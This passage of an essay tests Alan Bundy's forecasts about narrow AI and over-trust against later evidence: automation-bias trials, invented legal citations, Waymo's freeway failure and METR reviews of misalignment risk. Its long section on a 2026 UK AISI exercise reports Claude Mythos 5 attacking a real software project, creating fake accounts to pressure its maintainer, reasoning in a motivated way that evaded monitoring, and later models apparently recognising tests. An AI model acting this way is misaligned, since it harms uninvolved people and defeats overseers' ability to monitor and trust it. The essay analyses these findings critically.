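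A language model also differs from the Big Switch that Bundy dismissed. A Big Switch selects one specialist program before the work starts, and no specialist can use what another has learned. If a user asks how to tell a frightened patient about a scan, it must select either the medical program or the conversation program. In a language model, the same parameters hold what the network has learned about medicine and conversation, and both can affect the same sentence.

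Some models do contain a small switch, called a router, which saves computation by sending each token through only a few of many sub-networks. But developers train the router and sub-networks together, and do not assign one sub-network to law and another to chess. A model that calls outside programs, such as a calculator or a search engine, is closer to Bundy's picture. Even so, it can combine results from several programs within one task, which is the integration he said a switch could not provide.

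The economics that led Bundy to expect many different specialised machines have also changed. Training a large model is expensive, but the developer can sell the same model to programmers, translators and lawyers, few of whom could have paid for a system of their own.

### Machine proofs and long tasks

In theorem proving, Bundy's own field, general systems quickly caught up with dedicated ones. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Together they reached the silver-medal standard, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, reached the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, working from the questions in ordinary language.

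Bundy would have reason to be pleased as well as surprised by AlphaProof, because it combined machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which manipulates statements by explicit rules. In the 2020 interview he said he wanted the two to work together, and that he would tell machine-learning researchers at an upcoming workshop on AI and scientific discovery that they did not have the complete answer. In AlphaProof, a neural network searched for proofs and Lean, a symbolic program, checked every step, so nobody had to trust the network. This also comes close to the better ways of verifying AI systems that Bundy called for in 2017, though Lean verifies the system's proofs and not the system itself.

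Even a very hard proof is only one kind of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An hour of programming takes some planning, so the advances were no longer only in recognising patterns, as they had been in Fahlman's account.

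But half the time is a low standard for anyone who has to rely on the work. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a ten-hour horizon and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then

0.5^(t/10)

The task can be about an hour and a half long for a 90% chance of success, but only about nine minutes long for a 99% chance. METR's tasks are also mostly software, so the horizon measures the models' progress in one area and is little evidence of how broad their abilities are.

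Bundy's forecast that AI would stay narrow for the foreseeable future was therefore wrong within about six years. He also said that AGI was a long way off. Nobody has clearly built it yet, but it looks much closer than it did to him in 2020.

### Where AI is still narrow or uneven

Driving is the best surviving example of Bundy's zoo. Waymo's driverless taxis run on software that the company developed for driving, not on a general chatbot. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, using its own sensors and an on-board computer. In *EMMA* (Hwang and colleagues, 2024), Waymo's researchers adapted Gemini for driving. The resulting model could plan a car's path from camera images, but it could handle only a few frames at a time, did not use radar or laser sensors, and needed a lot of computing. Even in driving, the border between narrow and general systems is less firm than Bundy supposed,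 since a general model was a usable starting point for a driving system.

General-purpose models are also uneven in ability, partly because of their training. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This training helps less with business strategy or legal advice, which nobody can check automatically.

Specific failures are weaker evidence because they go out of date quickly. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, collected many of them, such as models losing track of information when a task demanded too much working memory, or sticking to a familiar pattern after the rules had changed. But many of the examples come from models such as GPT-4 and o1-mini, which newer ones have long since replaced. The survey also reports that GPT-3 mostly failed tests of whether it could work out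 what another person believes, while GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many of the standard ones.

Song and colleagues attribute some of the failures to causes that would persist from one model to the next. One is training to predict the next token, which they say favours completing patterns over deliberate reasoning. Gemini's gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad makes it hard to believe that this training rules out long and original reasoning, though the training may still make such reasoning less dependable.

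The failure on the list that matters most for Bundy's argument is what they call a robustness problem, where a model seems to do a task well until somebody changes the question slightly. The later models that passed the tests about other people's beliefs could still fail when the researchers altered a detail. A standard test doesn't reveal this, much as the test photographs didn't reveal the fault in the tank program.

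This unevenness makes Bundy's first remedy harder to carry out than it was in 2017. A vendor could say that a program diagnosed heart disease and nothing else, and a doctor could remember it. Nobody can state the limits of a general-purpose model so simply, because its failures may depend on how a user words the question. It was a mistake to infer from AlphaGo's skill at Go that it could hold a conversation, but a user who sees a current model write a good program and infers that it can also summarise a contract will usually be right, and so has little warning of the cases where it can't.

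## Harm since 2017: over-trusted systems and capable systems that break limits

One form of the over-trust that worried Bundy is automation bias, psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it among pilots and have since tested doctors for it by giving them advice the researchers knew was wrong.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

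In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians got correct recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

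Physicians with correct recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with flawed ones, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1%. The average gap understates how badly the errors misled people, because only three cases contained errors. If the whole gap arose in those cases, it was about 28 points there. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap may have been about 40 points among those who did.

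But the trial had no group working without AI, so nobody can tell from these figures how the misled physicians would have done alone. Some of the gap must come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, is harder to explain in this way. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even for very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Specialists working alone would be unlikely to misread more than half of these images. Still, the researchers had made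 up the suggestions, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

These experiments support Bundy's claim that people over-trust AI, but not his explanation, because the radiologists inferred nothing about the AI's other skills. They thought it was a product for reading mammograms, used it for that, and trusted it too much after it gave ten right answers.

Doctors do not always defer to AI systems, and sometimes the advice helps them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary practice, where a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale, but nobody planted errors in the trial, so it cannot show what they would have done with bad advice. In *Performance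 of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, though not of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

### Invented cases in court

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented cases of over-trust are in court. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by an AI system, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had grown to 1,398 by early May 2026 and, according to the legal technology company Vaquill, to 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them from the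 United States.

That is about five new entries a day in 2026, up from fewer than two a day in 2025. The pace was about the same before and after May. The figures are rough, because Charlotin also adds older decisions as he finds them.

The count does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain correct AI research. It also leaves out invented cases that no court noticed. Many of the people on the list had no lawyer and perhaps no better source of help, but others were professionals. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. Some entries name products made for lawyers rather than general chatbots.

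Bundy's heart program contained nothing about cancer, but a chatbot that invents a case usually has broad legal knowledge. It can state the legal test correctly, apply it to the facts and set out the argument as a lawyer would, then support it with a judgment that no court gave. The user correctly sees that the system is broadly capable but wrongly assumes that every sentence is equally reliable. The invented citation also looks like a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language may worsen automation bias in medicine, but the studies it reviews did not test this directly.

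Experience with a tool can strengthen misplaced trust in it. If a tool invents one citation in 50, independently of the others, a brief with 30 citations has about a 45% chance of containing at least one false citation (1 − 0.98³⁰). A lawyer who checks five of them will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the rest are fine.

### Driverless cars at a closed freeway

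The driverless car is a better example of the narrow machine Bundy had in mind. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune reported this in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

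Even a person who had never seen a closure like this would understand what a row of police cars across the road means. The car had excellent driving skills but handled this situation badly, and nobody was at the wheel to correct it. The scale of the danger also matched what Bundy expected, since it was limited to the people on one stretch of road.

The same article's headline, however, is favourable to driverless cars. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bundy warned about trusting machines too much, but refusing to trust a machine that is safer than the alternative can also hurt people. A city that banned the cars because of a frightening video could end up with more people injured, and some of them might die.

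The figure comes from Waymo itself, and most of the miles were probably driven on city streets, because the company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. It therefore does not show that the freeway ban was wrong. California let the cars keep running in cities, where the evidence for them was strongest, and stopped them on freeways, where they had just failed. Bundy wanted trust to be given separately for each setting in this way.

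### A capable model attacks a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave a security exercise to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

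In the worst of these runs, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It then made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated why by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The investigators edited the summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real.

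After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 in place, it still carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

Bundy could describe this as a case of giving too much authority to a machine with poor judgement. The model misread its situation, often for silly reasons. It took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that he was part of the exercise, though many real programmers use them. AISI had relied on the model to respect a boundary that was not physically enforced. It has since tightened its testing environment and monitoring, as it would after any accident with an over-trusted machine. In a separate analysis of incidents in its own tests, Anthropic likewise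 found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on measures of biased reasoning and recklessness.

The other interpretation is that the model was misaligned, meaning that it tried to complete its task in a way that neither Anthropic nor the institute wanted. Three findings favour this interpretation.

- Its mistakes all pointed in one direction. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one of them supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mere poor judgement should sometimes have led it to stop without good reason.
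- Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these bad arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain them.
- The model could give the right answer about harm when somebody asked, and attacked anyway.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks, whether or not they were true, but this is a hypothesis because they had no access to the training details. The gap between answers and behaviour also depended partly on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, but slight or absent in the rest.

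To check whether the incident was a one-off, they also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
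| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

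GPT-5.5 never tried the attack, mostly because it was difficult rather than because the model judged it wrong. This offers limited reassurance, since greater ability makes the attack less difficult. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempts rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as they became more capable, and it also rose from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5. The result for GPT-6 Astra should be read with caution because in 89% of its runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have thought, correctly, that there was nobody to hurt.

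Anthropic's later models attacked far less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. The lower attack rate may therefore be evidence that better judgement is the cure, or it may only show that the later models are better at recognising tests.

Misalignment explains more of the evidence about Mythos 5 than poor judgement does, mainly because the errors were so one-sided. Bundy's advice would still have prevented the incident, since a model with no internet connection cannot attack a real project. But the cause matters, because problems due to poor judgement should fade as models improve, while misaligned models would be able to do more damage.

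In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR considered how much damage such models could do. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low in July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, but removed nothing.

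Bundy was therefore probably still right in July 2026 that AI did not yet threaten humanity. But METR thought the machines' limits kept people safe, whereas Bundy saw those limits as the danger. Both can be true, because Bundy was thinking of a system that fails at a job it was given, and METR of one that might pursue something nobody asked for. The protection METR described is also temporary. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the risk of catastrophe from AI that speeds up AI research to be low. But it added that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk.

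### Can a model know what it doesn't know?

Bundy's first remedy was a system that recognises its limits and warns the user. A general-purpose model can do part of this more easily because its training text covers cancer as well as heart disease. It can also answer "I don't know", but it often guesses instead.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, explained why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's the way it can learn spelling from many examples. They argued that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been trained to predict text should get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. The volume and page number of a court judgment are similar facts, which helps to explain why chatbots invent them.

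Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right then expects to score

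p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers, and 0 if it declines. The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should decline, while one that is 95% sure would expect 0.5 and should answer.

In OpenAI's own tests on a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking the models by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

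So developers can make models more honest about gaps in their knowledge, at least for questions with short answers. The AISI investigation suggests that such honesty is not enough once a model acts on its own. Mythos 5 could recognise that an attack was out of bounds when asked, but did not use that knowledge while it worked. The kind of warning system Bundy wanted has to work unprompted during the task.

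The explanations Bundy asked for can also mislead. Mythos 5 explained its reasoning at length and in terms a user could follow, but the explanations were wrong in a way that made the attack look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the bad behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it. Verification, his other engineering remedy, is harder too, because engineers learn what a model does by testing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

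### The law on limits and automation bias

Bundy also wanted designers to have a duty to provide warnings. The European Union's AI Act comes close to imposing one for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. The instructions must also cover hardware and maintenance, as in the code that Bundy and Clutterbuck drafted in 1985. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system. It also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to remain aware of "automation bias".

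Knowing that AI systems make mistakes may not protect users much. The physicians in Pakistan had just finished a course on evaluating AI output, and wrong advice still misled them. Being able to stop a system helps only if someone notices that it has gone wrong.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have had a narrower duty since August 2025 to describe their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them.

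Even when Articles 13 and 14 take effect, they will not cover much of the over-trust described here. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law, but not a chatbot that a lawyer uses to write a brief. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a computer that decides when to launch nuclear missiles.
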